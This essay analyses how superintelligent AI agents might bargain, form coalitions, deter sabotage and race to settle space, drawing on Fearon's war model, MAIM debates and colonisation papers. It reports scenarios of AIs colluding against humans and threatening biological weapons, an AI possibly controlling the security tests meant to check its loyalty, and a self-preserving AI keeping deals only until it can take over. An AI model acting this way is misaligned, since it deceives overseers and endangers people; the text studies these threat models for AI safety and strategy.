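In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the weaker side obtains 75 per cent of space through threats. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, but they have conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them. Elara-3 accepts the remaining 25 per cent for America and its allies. In Fearon's model, Elara-3 could expect 90 per cent of space from a war, before subtracting the harm of fighting, so it would accept 25 per cent only if it considered that harm at least as bad as losing 65 per cent of space. In the scenario, it accepts because it hates death and destruction and dislikes gambling with everything it has. A doesn't care about casualties, so outsiders can't expect such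 terms from it.

Fearon also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. An outsider may be able to give up part of its independence, since an AI could run on a tenth of its computers and a human city could give up most of its land. Powell (2006) argues that settlements better than war exist even when the sides can't divide what they are fighting over. One such settlement is a lottery, which Fearon says Mafia bosses apparently used to share out construction contracts. An outsider could accept a one-in-twenty chance of being left alone, but if it won, somebody would have to make A keep its word.

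### Why a good bargain might fail

Suppose A agrees to give the outsider 8, paid as a yearly income with that present value. A keeps growing, and after some years it is certain to win a war without losses. Nothing then stops it from taking the income back. If the outsider values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's, the deal has to last about ten years to be worth more than the 3 it could expect from fighting at once. If the outsider expected A to break its promise sooner, it would do better to fight at once, even though it would almost certainly lose.

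Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides know a bargain would be better than war and judge each other's strength correctly, but the side growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's terms. He concludes that declining states start preventive wars mainly because they fear the peace they will have to accept later. Powell likewise traces bargaining breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in power. Such shifts seem likely where AIs can improve themselves.

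The same problem makes it hard for an outsider with a nearly finished shield to buy A off. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year and is worth 20 in total, and the shield will be ready next year. If A has a 95 per cent chance of winning, attacking now is worth 19 to it, minus the cost of the war. The most the outsider can hand over before the shield is ready is this year's income of 1. It could promise to keep paying after that, but A would have no way to collect. A will therefore attack unless the war would cost it more than 18.

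A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also rule out every settlement. Suppose A wins 99 per cent of the time if it attacks by surprise and 90 per cent of the time if the outsider does, with the same war costs of 5 and 2. A will hold back only if a settlement gives it at least 94, but the outsider needs at least 8, which leaves A with at most 92. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both like to live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the first betrayal kills the victim. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, since even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason this way, but he thinks they leave less room for agreement. The effect could be stronger for software, if one successful intrusion can disable an opponent in seconds.

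In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to deals between humans and AIs. They accept that an AI that is useful to humans but can't yet overpower them might strike a deal that benefits both. But an AI bent on preserving itself would probably keep the deal only until it could take over. They think negotiation relies on a balance of power in which neither side can be sure of winning. Two countries that can destroy each other have a stable reason for peace, but that reason disappears if one finds a safe way to destroy the other.

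They also compare AIs to species. A predator that hunted its prey to extinction would starve. But developers design AIs to do what humans do, which makes the AIs more like an invasive species that moves into a native species' niche and leaves it diminished or extinct. The comparison fits A's position fairly well, since A wants the outsiders' land and energy and can do their work itself. However, species can't sign contracts or pay one another, so their history is weak evidence about what bargaining could achieve.

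In Fearon's model, a bargain also requires less than a balance of power. At odds of 19 to 1 against it, the outsider could still get up to 10, and even if it were certain to lose, it could get something as long as A would lose something by fighting. But if A keeps growing until it can win without losing anything, Bengio and colleagues are right that A has no reason to bargain, apart from its own scruples or someone else's willingness to enforce the bargain.

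Even a party that means to keep its word may be unable to prove it. According to Fearon, Japan had good reasons before the war of 1904 to think that Russia underrated its army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its forces were strong, and revealing its plans could have spoiled them. An outsider with a hidden trap in its computers has the same difficulty. If it shows A the trap, A can disarm it, and if it doesn't, A may assume that the outsider is bluffing.

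In principle, AIs could settle such doubts by showing each other their code, which human governments can't do with their intentions. But an enemy could use the code to find where to attack, and the owner might show a harmless version while running a different one. In AI 2027, American diplomats say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if China let them examine it. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree instead to run American tests on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes, but it may have been in charge of security on those computers.

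The weaker party has the most to lose from this. A might be able to predict what an outsider will do by reading its code, while the outsider may not understand A's code even if A publishes all of it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the human leaders accept Consensus-1 partly because they aren't intelligent enough to see that its treaty covers far more than they think.

An outsider that can't verify A's promises could still try to make itself indispensable. In the same scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate without trusting each other because neither can seize power alone. They embed copies of themselves throughout each other's work, in something like a corporate merger. An outsider could offer A a similar partnership, but A would have strong reason to learn whatever the outsider knows and stop depending on it as soon as possible.

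## Whether other superintelligences would protect outsiders

An outsider that can neither resist A nor bargain with it may still survive if another superintelligence protects it. States have often joined forces against a conqueror, which gives some reason to hope for such protection. But those states feared being conquered next, and agents behind impregnable defences have much less to fear.

### Coalitions against a leader

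Millidge, who analysed the war between galaxies, argued in January 2026 that the strongest superintelligence would probably not end up ruling alone. He says a single winner could emerge because an agent with more resources can acquire new ones faster, so a small lead should widen until its holder can overwhelm everyone else. This usually happens in strategy games such as Civilization when one human plays against the computer, but when several humans play, they see the leader pulling away and attack it together. Millidge expects superintelligences to do the same, which would leave several in power, in coalitions of roughly equal strength. The exception is extremely fast growth, which could put the leader out of reach before the others combined.

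Suppose five superintelligences have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, strengths add up, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can beat any one of the others, but it would draw with the two weakest together and lose to any other pair. If it conquers one of the weakest before anyone reacts, and keeps all that agent's resources, it has 45 and the remaining three have 55. They can still stop it, but only if all three join, because no two have more than 40. A second conquest would give the leader at least 60, and no coalition could then beat it.

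The leader could also overtake the other four combined by growing faster than they do. If its strength rises by 20 per cent a year and theirs by 10 per cent, this takes just under ten years. If its strength doubles every year while theirs grows by half, it takes about three years. But if all five grow at the same percentage rate, the leader's share stays at 30 per cent. A lead widens in the way Millidge describes only if having more resources also raises the growth rate.

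*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dominance depends mainly on speed. A company or government becomes a hegemon if it reaches "escape velocity", the level of power beyond which its position sustains itself, before those it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and act. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all won quickly at first, then slowed down, which gave their enemies time to combine. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side against Nazi Germany. The post therefore predicts an American hegemon if the transition to superintelligence is fast enough, and openings for China and smaller powers if it takes decades.

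Three failed conquerors are a selective sample, though. The state of Qin defeated six rivals one after another and unified China in 221 BC, although several of them had formed alliances against it. A reader of the LessWrong post also points out that copies of one AI can probably coordinate better than AIs from different developers. If so, a coalition of such AIs would act more slowly than the leading AI it was trying to stop.

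### What impregnable defences change

Now suppose that A is the agent with a strength of 30 and that all five agents have impregnable defences. The other four have a combined strength of 70, but they still can't get through A's defences to punish it, and each knows that A can't get through theirs. They can only stop A from making gains outside, by destroying the machines it sends out or by getting to the disputed resources first.

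Their fear may not disappear completely, because a defence is impregnable only against the resources that rivals have now. Suppose that overcoming B would take 100 units of resources, which is more than the other four have between them. If A has 30 and absorbs the outsiders' 80, it will have 110, which is enough to overcome B. B therefore has a selfish reason to keep the outsiders' resources away from A. It would have no such reason if overcoming it took 1,000 units. Stronger defences therefore give their owners less selfish reason to care what happens to anyone else.

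Even a frightened B doesn't have to keep the outsiders alive or independent. It could seize their mines itself, destroy them, or agree with A and C on how to divide them. Russia, Prussia and Austria made such a deal in 1772, when each took some of Poland's territory, partly so that none would gain too much on the other two. Millidge thinks the obvious way for superintelligences to end a stalemate would be to divide the universe in proportion to their power. Outsiders have almost no power, so such a split would leave them with almost nothing.

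### Guarding someone else's territory

The easiest way for B to protect outsiders would be to take them in. Software can travel at the speed of light if B has computers to run it on, and people can follow more slowly, but farmland and mines cannot be moved.

B needs forces near outsiders to protect them where they live. Suppose A's machines are just outside a city five light-minutes from B. B would see an attack five minutes after it began, and a laser beam fired in response would take another five minutes to arrive. A cyberattack could be over in less than a second. B would therefore have to station weapons in the city beforehand, along with a mind that could use them without asking B first. That mind would be outside B's own defences, so A could study it, try to persuade it or capture it, and might learn from it how B's defences work.

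The resources needed for this protection depend on the kind of attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, five units of troops fully secure a border with ten points, so guarding an outsider with an equally long border takes another five. But once B has removed the flaws from a program, it needs few extra resources to give the repaired version to a million outsiders instead of one. The outsiders would have to trust that B hadn't left itself a way in.

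B also has to convince A that it would fight. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attacker expect to fail, while deterrence by punishment makes it expect to end up worse off even if it succeeds. Punishment is weak here because A's home is safe. If A would gain 50 by taking the city unopposed but lose 10 in machines if B fought, A will attack unless it thinks B is more than 83 per cent likely to fight. Denial is more reliable because, if B has already installed weapons that fire automatically and can stop the attack, A has no reason to wonder whether B would fight.

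During the Cold War, the United States faced a similar problem when it promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Using them would have exposed American cities to Soviet missiles. French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would trade New York for Paris, and France kept its own nuclear weapons. The United States tried to make its promise more believable by stationing soldiers in Europe. Its garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued that their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

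B's promise would be easier to believe in one respect, because B would risk only what it sends outside its shield, whereas an American president had to risk the destruction of the country. A's shield also makes it safer for A to attack.

The comparison is discouraging in other respects. The United States could threaten Moscow, but B can't threaten A's home. A small garrison of machines wouldn't commit B to anything either, since B could replace any it lost without retaliating. The Americans also had good reason to fear a Soviet Union that controlled Western Europe's industry, while B may have nothing to fear from A's expansion. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have invaded Western Europe without the American guarantee, so the fact that it never invaded doesn't prove the guarantee worked.

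### Who would pay

Outsiders might pay for protection themselves. In the earlier tax example, an outsider produced 8 units a year and A took 4. If protecting the outsider costs B 2 a year, any price between 2 and 4 is profitable for B and leaves the outsider better off than under A's tax. If C can also protect it, competition should push the price down towards 2. Without a competitor, nothing stops B from raising its price or taking everything, so outsiders should be wary of depending on B alone.

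Suppose instead that the outsiders can't give anything in return for protection, but B and C would each gain the equivalent of 4 units of resources from keeping A out, because A would otherwise grow. Protection takes 6 units. Neither B nor C would provide it alone, since that would mean spending 6 to gain 4. If they split it equally, each spends 3 and comes out 1 ahead. Each would still prefer the other to provide all of it, but this is manageable with two protectors because both know that the plan fails if either refuses. With twenty possible protectors who each gain 1, the total benefit is 20 and protection still takes 6, but nobody will provide it alone and everybody can hope that others will.

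An agent that cares about the outsiders for their own sake doesn't need any of this. If every protected agent other than A has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to help, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration, the chance that at least one is willing is 19 per cent with two such agents and 77 per cent with fourteen. But the chances may not be independent. Developers copy one another's methods, so perhaps nearly all the superintelligences would care about humans, or nearly none would.

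Whether one willing protector is enough depends on how much stronger defence is than attack. If a unit of defence stops one unit of attack, B's strength of 20 can't hold a city against A's 30. If it stops ten units, B needs only 3 to match everything A has, and free-riding by the others hardly matters. Yudkowsky's scenario needs defences so strong that nobody can break into a superintelligence's territory, but the same technology would let a single benevolent superintelligence protect many outsiders, as long as it could fortify their homes before A arrived. Yudkowsky's sequence has twelve good AIs ahead of the aggressor, so they would have had time.

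If only a few places are easy to fortify, such as a compact computer deep inside an asteroid, B might be safe at home but unable to protect a city. A could also wear B down by attacking many outsiders at once. If B needs 3 units to defend each city that A might attack in full force, its 20 units can cover six cities. If there are a hundred cities, B can't station enough units in each, and A can choose where to strike.

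### Before anyone has a shield

While the superintelligences are still building their defences, anyone can still be attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this period. In their simplest model, the leader disempowers its rival if the attack time (AT) is shorter than the lag (LT) plus the defence time (DT).

The leader therefore wins whenever the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Suppose someone is confident that the lag will be months, that attack and defence will take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. With one set of probabilities that fits this view, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. The time an AI takes to become capable of attack or defence makes no difference, because they assume it delays both agents equally.

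In the next version, the leader can choose whether to attack. Let p be its estimate of the chance of success, and let W, F and N be the values it puts on winning, on failing and on not attacking. It attacks if

pW + (1 − p)F > N.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure brings a substantial penalty. If winning is worth 100, failing 0 and not attacking 10, the leader will attack whenever its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. If rivals can punish a failed attack, so that failing is worth −90, that threshold rises to about 53 per cent. The second agent can attack too, but its attack arrives before the leader's defence only if the time needed to build an attack plus the leader's lead time is less than the time needed to build a defence (AT + LT < DT). Preparing an attack also risks leaving it defenceless if the leader attacks first, so it usually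 does better to build a shield.

Uncertainty about who is ahead and a larger number of rivals both make every agent more cautious. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less confidence in its own attack and more reason to expect someone else's. Having more rivals also lowers its chance of being the only one left. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of beating all four. In practice, it would also have to divide its resources among four attacks.

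These results make a world of several protected agents more plausible, but they don't show that any of those agents would help an outsider. An agent in the models can attack, defend itself or pursue other goals, but it can't join a coalition or defend a third party. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also leave out bargaining and assume that the agents make their decision only once.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

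Governments might act before anyone gains sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks such control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The older doctrine relies on retaliation after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM rivals try to stop the dangerous AI from being finished.

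A state threatens to begin with covert sabotage and, if that fails, to escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The main example of what a rival mustn't do is fully automate AI research, by having thousands of AIs design their successors with little human involvement.

MAIM depends on projects remaining vulnerable, so it is close to the opposite of an impregnable defence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Most developers have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects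 in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Critics doubt that a rival could tell when someone's AI progress justified an attack. Abecassis's essay for MIRI notes that AI takes over research gradually, so there may never be a moment that clearly does. A model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training. Governments could threaten sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that nations would find it harder to monitor one another's progress than the deterrence plan assumes.

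Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

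A more serious objection is that sabotage may only slow a project down, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also reports that, in war games about AI, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

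Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, even if sabotage worked. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or rivals destroy it, so a determined government might as well try. If the project costs 5 and success is worth 100, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of succeeding.

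Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, it may choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to other states. They don't believe a state would keep racing regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response. But if it did, these benefits would only give the other states more time, and they would still have to decide whether to go to war.

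Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM can't be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because a state may not know who sabotaged it and so might retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM depends on stopping projects, not on retaliation, and that anonymous sabotage can stop a project too. They are right, but anonymity also makes it easier to provoke a war between two countries by sabotaging one of them.

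### Why an unfinished shield invites attack

A government that expects a rival's AI project to be safe from attack by next year has to decide now whether to attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that better security could make sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on threats to launch missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow safe range in which security is good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, but poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

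Hendrycks and Khoja accept that part of this danger is real. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

Nuclear weapons created a similar temptation, but retaliation held it in check. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the comparison with a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

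(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With D at 100 and I at 10, the prize must exceed 120 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 1,000 if the chance is one in ten. A state that can reliably retaliate is therefore fairly safe if it waits. The paper assumes that the winner of an AI race will dominate the loser completely, which would leave the loser unable to retaliate. If the winner instead loses control of its AI, the loser shares in the disaster. Waiting doesn't protect the loser in either case. But if the second agent can complete its own shield in time, waiting becomes safe again.

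The fear of domination can cause a war even if domination is impossible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that AI could help a state find enemy submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They note that Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. A government that isn't sure of either prediction may still act hastily in a crisis, because it can't count a rival's AI capabilities as it can count missiles, and a secret cyberattack might already have disabled some of its own weapons.

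The leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to attack them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise is hard to believe. An aggressive leader would make the same promise and break it later, because the gains from domination could far outweigh any damage to its reputation. A sincere leader might also change its mind, or a less restrained government might replace it. The same doubts apply to a superintelligence that promises to protect outsiders once its own defences are complete.

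Rivals don't need perfect reassurance, however. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that domination is possible, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader would use its power to destroy them. If a rival puts each of these chances at 80 per cent, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. If it counts its own destruction as a loss of 100, and a war that was sure to stop the project as a loss of 30, it does better to fight. If credible restraint by the leader halves the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would destroy it, the combined chance falls to 26 per cent, and the rival does better to wait.

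Patell and Guest think the most demanding case, in which the leader is certain to gain overwhelming power, would need technical breakthroughs as well as promises. The leader would have to make attacking difficult or impossible for itself, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. For A, this might mean giving up the machines it would use outside its shield.

Another approach is to make every side less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja think an opaque and heavily protected race would cause panic.

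Both views could be right, depending on when each side becomes safe. If A finishes its shield in January and B finishes in June, B has a reason to attack before January, and A can attack B with little risk from then until June. If they finish in the same week, neither has much opportunity to attack. Outsiders who aren't building a shield gain nothing from A and B finishing together, and they lose the ability to stop either one.

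### How close the race is

As Hendrycks and Khoja reported in 2025, Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI capabilities, and they question whether either country could gain a decisive lead.

If the first superintelligences are this close together, several of them are more likely to finish their defences. Suppose a rival emerges two months after the leader and needs three months to build its defences. It is safe five months after the leader emerges, so a leader that needs six months to prepare an attack is too late, but one that needs four still wins. A short lag therefore helps the rival only if attacks take longer to prepare than defences.

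The lag could also grow. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could bring one country to superintelligence and leave the others far behind, even if the countries were only months apart when that research began.

The LessWrong post on escape velocity sees early signs in business that Anthropic is pulling ahead and that its competitors are reacting. Anthropic's revenue grew at a speed that, according to the post, surprised many people with different beliefs about AI progress. The post interprets a price war started by Meta, and cooperation among large AI companies on openly released models, as attempts to hold Anthropic back. It judges that Anthropic's opponents are still stronger combined, though perhaps not for much longer. Revenue is a poor measure of the power to defeat a coalition, since governments can tax, regulate or seize a company that earns more than all its rivals.

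## Growth and settlement without conquest

An agent could come to hold nearly everything by claiming what nobody owns yet, without attacking anyone. Humanity uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. One agent's shield can't stop another from claiming a star that the first hasn't reached.

### Small differences in growth

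Let A and B start with equal resources. A reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year. B spends a fifth of its earnings on its humans and grows by 8 per cent. After t years, A's holdings are

(1.10/1.08)^t

times B's. The ratio reaches 2 after 38 years and 99 after about 250. By then B has more than 200 million times what it started with, but only 1 per cent of the total.

For this to happen, the unowned resources have to last 250 years, long enough for the two agents' joint holdings to grow about eleven billionfold. If the resources run out when joint holdings have grown a thousandfold, growth stops after about 77 years and the shares stay near 81 to 19. The growth in the last row of the table is roughly the increase from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output.

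| Growth in joint holdings before unowned resources run out | Years | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26 | 62% | 38% |
| 1,000 times | 77 | 81% | 19% |
| 1 million times | 152 | 94% | 6% |
| 20 trillion times | 329 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If both agents grew twice as fast, they would reach the same shares in half the time. The shares depend on how much there is to claim and on how A's growth rate compares with B's, not on their absolute growth rates.

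The shares stop changing because A can then grow only by taking from B, and B's shield prevents that. A shield protects a weak agent as well as a strong one. If C had started equal to the others and never expanded, it would hold and keep about one part in 2,000 after the thousandfold growth. But weak agents can't later take what they failed to claim, because A's shield is just as good.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. The loser may run out of resources and die, or it may survive, perhaps without falling in number, but hold an ever smaller share of resources. B loses only in the second way. Bostrom questions whether such losers could keep their property in the long run, but an impregnable defence would let them do so.

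Outsiders have no such protection. A war against them may not be worth the delay while A can still grow quickly elsewhere. But once everything else has an owner, outsiders are all that A has left to take.

### How far behind a defender can fall

Faster growth can also overcome a defence. Suppose A and B start with equal resources, A grows at 10 per cent a year and B at 8 per cent, and A needs ten times B's resources to break in. A reaches that ratio after about 125 years if growth continues that long. If unowned resources run out after thousandfold growth, A stops at about four times B's resources and B is safe. If they last until millionfold growth, A reaches about sixteen times B's resources and can break in. B would then need a defensive advantage of more than about sixteen to one to stay safe.

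AIs that want only to protect people on Earth may have to colonise space. An AI that works for a police force or a government might stay on Earth because its owners don't care about space or its mandate doesn't extend there. A hostile AI that escaped could then use the resources it found in space to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or to steer an asteroid. On this argument, defenders must mobilise enough resources and investigate enough new science to beat any weapon that someone could make from the resources and science they leave alone.

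Large, thin structures in space are fragile, so a projectile from Earth might wreck a giant laser using few resources. That would help against the first laser, but probably not against an opponent with a million of them. Defensive advantage offers more hope, because a defender with a tenfold advantage needs only a tenth of the resources the attacker could mobilise. But Earth gets so little of the Sun's light that even a tenth is far more than the planet can supply, so C would have to expand too to stay safe.

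### The race for the Sun

One proposal in space governance divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, an agent might win control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If none does, one might win the solar system in the second stage by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, one might win the galaxy in the third by reaching most of its stars first. The proposal's author guesses that the first stage decides about 70 per cent of the outcome and the second about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

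The second stage matters because solar collectors can power the machines that make more collectors. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) analyses how a civilisation could settle other galaxies, and an early version of the paper describes dismantling Mercury for material. This would take about 31 years, with 99 per cent of the mining in the last four, so the total mined would double roughly every seven months.

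If two agents grow at the same rate and one has a lead of L years, its advantage stays at

2^(L/D),

where D is the doubling time in years. With a doubling time of seven months, a four-year lead is worth about 100 to 1. The proposal's own figure is 80 to 1, so that a rival who started four years after a $500 million project would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. With a doubling time of five years, the same lead is worth only 1.7 to 1. Nobody knows the real figure, and the author admits that the estimate for a complete swarm, between 20 and 60 years, is a personal judgement.

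The leader could also take its rivals' sunlight, without breaking any shield, by putting its own collectors closer to the Sun. B would then have to fall back on stored fusion fuel. B could respond by building closer still, until heat stopped them both. A flat black panel facing the Sun reaches about 60 °C at Earth's distance and about 1,200 °C at a twentieth of that distance.

Critics doubt that anyone would get a four-year lead. Every power with the necessary technology could make the same calculation, and none would let a year of such growth pass without taking part. The author replies that a swarm could at first be disguised as asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and then only briefly. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and a project bigger than the Apollo programme is hard to hide. Sending power across planetary distances and protecting equipment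 from radiation would also be difficult, which counts against permanent control by one agent.

Another objection is that growth on Earth could settle the contest before anyone builds a swarm. Humanity uses about one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If A grew at 10 per cent a year and B at 8 per cent, they would take about a century to reach the point of using all of it, and A would then hold 86 per cent of the total, which isn't complete control. A's share could be higher if larger economies also grew faster, because the gap between the two growth rates would then widen as A's lead increased.

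### How fast and how cheaply an agent could settle space

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation already spanning a star system could send probes throughout the reachable universe with modest resources. They prefer fixed launchers to rockets, which waste most of their energy accelerating their own fuel. About six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to begin.

The Sun emits 8 × 10^30 joules in six hours. Without losses, that energy would accelerate about 600 billion tonnes to half the speed of light, or 6,000 tonnes for each of a hundred million galaxies. The probes have to carry whatever they need to slow down. A few machines that can copy themselves would be enough, because nobody is there to resist them, whereas an invasion fleet would have to arrive in strength.

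Nobody has built such a probe. Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the literature and found no book or scientific paper arguing that space colonisation is impossible in principle. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge accepts that intergalactic probes are feasible but warns that a change in cosmology or physics could dramatically alter this assessment.

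Growth by a fixed percentage can't continue among the stars. If an agent expands in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time. Its yearly growth rate after t years is therefore 3/t, which is 3 per cent after 100 years and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. From then on, A and B compete mainly on the speed of their probes.

A small difference in speed can decide almost everything. Say B launches first with probes that travel at v₂, and A launches L years later with faster ones that travel at v₁. A's probes overtake B's at a distance of

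d = L/(1/v₂ − 1/v₁),

in light-years if the speeds are fractions of the speed of light. If B's probes travel at 0.49 and A's at 0.5, a ten-year head start gets B the stars within about 245 light-years. A gets to everything beyond that first, including nearly the whole galaxy. To reach Andromeda ahead of A, B would need a head start of about 100,000 years.

### Keeping rivals at home

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge identifies two predictable points at which one agent could gain a decisive advantage: the creation of the first artificial general intelligence and the start of interstellar settlement. Galaxies are hard to conquer once settled, so an agent that keeps its rivals from launching self-replicating probes will get most of the reachable universe, even if the rivals survive at home. He suggests that the agent might prevent these launches by cutting its rivals off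 from most of a Dyson sphere's energy.

A would have to use force to do this, but only outside its rivals' shields. Its success would depend on how many probes B could launch. With the 10^15 watts it had in the siege example, B could accelerate a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light about every four hours, or roughly 2,300 times a year. If A stopped 999 out of every 1,000, about two would still get through each year, and one could be enough because the probes can copy themselves.

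The launcher is a much easier target than the probes. Even at an acceleration of a million metres per second squared, about 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe needs a track 14 million km long to reach half the speed of light. That is 36 times the distance to the Moon, far too long to fit inside a compact shield. B could use a short launcher and slow probes instead. But a probe travelling at 100 km per second would take nearly 13,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, while one of A's fast probes would take less than nine.

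Millidge thinks the ban would have to last for thousands and potentially millions of years, because probes need that long to establish themselves in distant galaxies so firmly that nobody can easily displace them. The ban could be much shorter if B's probes were no faster than A's. B's probes would then arrive everywhere later than A's by at least the length of the ban. The ban would have to last only as long as a new settlement needs to fortify itself, which might be decades or centuries.

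The long estimate makes sense if B could later build much faster probes. If A's probes travelled to Andromeda at half the speed of light, B's could make the trip in 2.2 million years less by travelling at 0.9 times the speed of light, so A would have to hold B back for at least that long. If A's probes travelled at 0.99 times the speed of light, B's could make the trip at most about 25,000 years faster. A should therefore launch probes close to the physical limit if it wants to keep the ban short.

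While the ban lasted, A's rivals would have a strong reason to unite against its blockade, since they could lose access to nearly everything they hadn't already claimed.

### The fastest settlers

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settlers would come to dominate the edge of an expanding civilisation. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever lands first. If a colony stays at an oasis for s years and its seeds then travel a distance x at speed v, the settlers advance at an average speed of

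x/(s + x/v).

For jumps of 10 light-years at half the speed of light, a 20-year stay after each jump gives an average speed of a quarter of the speed of light, and a 10-year stay gives a third.

A colony that launches seeds sooner also launches fewer, because it has had less time to grow. If 99 seeds in 100 die on the way, a colony must launch at least 100 to replace itself. Any group of settlers that can launch more than it needs could leave a little earlier and pull ahead. Its descendants then become the new frontier, and this repeats until each frontier colony founds only one successor on average.

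Hanson also finds that the survivors would value tough seeds far more than plain ones. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the trip, a seed that penetrates twice as far has a one-in-a-million chance, so it is worth a million plain ones.

These settlers would pursue speed ruthlessly but have little use for war. The model assumes that the first seed to land on an oasis owns it, and ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend. A colony that stopped to fight its neighbours or look after humans would fall behind the frontier.

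The result depends on colonies having different or changeable values and the freedom to act on them. If one agent's probes all kept the same goals, selection would have little variety to act on, although several competing agents would provide some. Law could slow the race if someone enforced it. In a March 1998 email to Wei Dai, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

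In two versions of the model, Hanson shows that selection favours settlers who wait until growth at home slows down. His later paper *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) assumes that technology has long since reached hard limits, so latecomers find space already taken and have no better engines with which to catch up. The same is true in his later model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand and stop others from arising in the space they hold.

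### What an empty sky suggests

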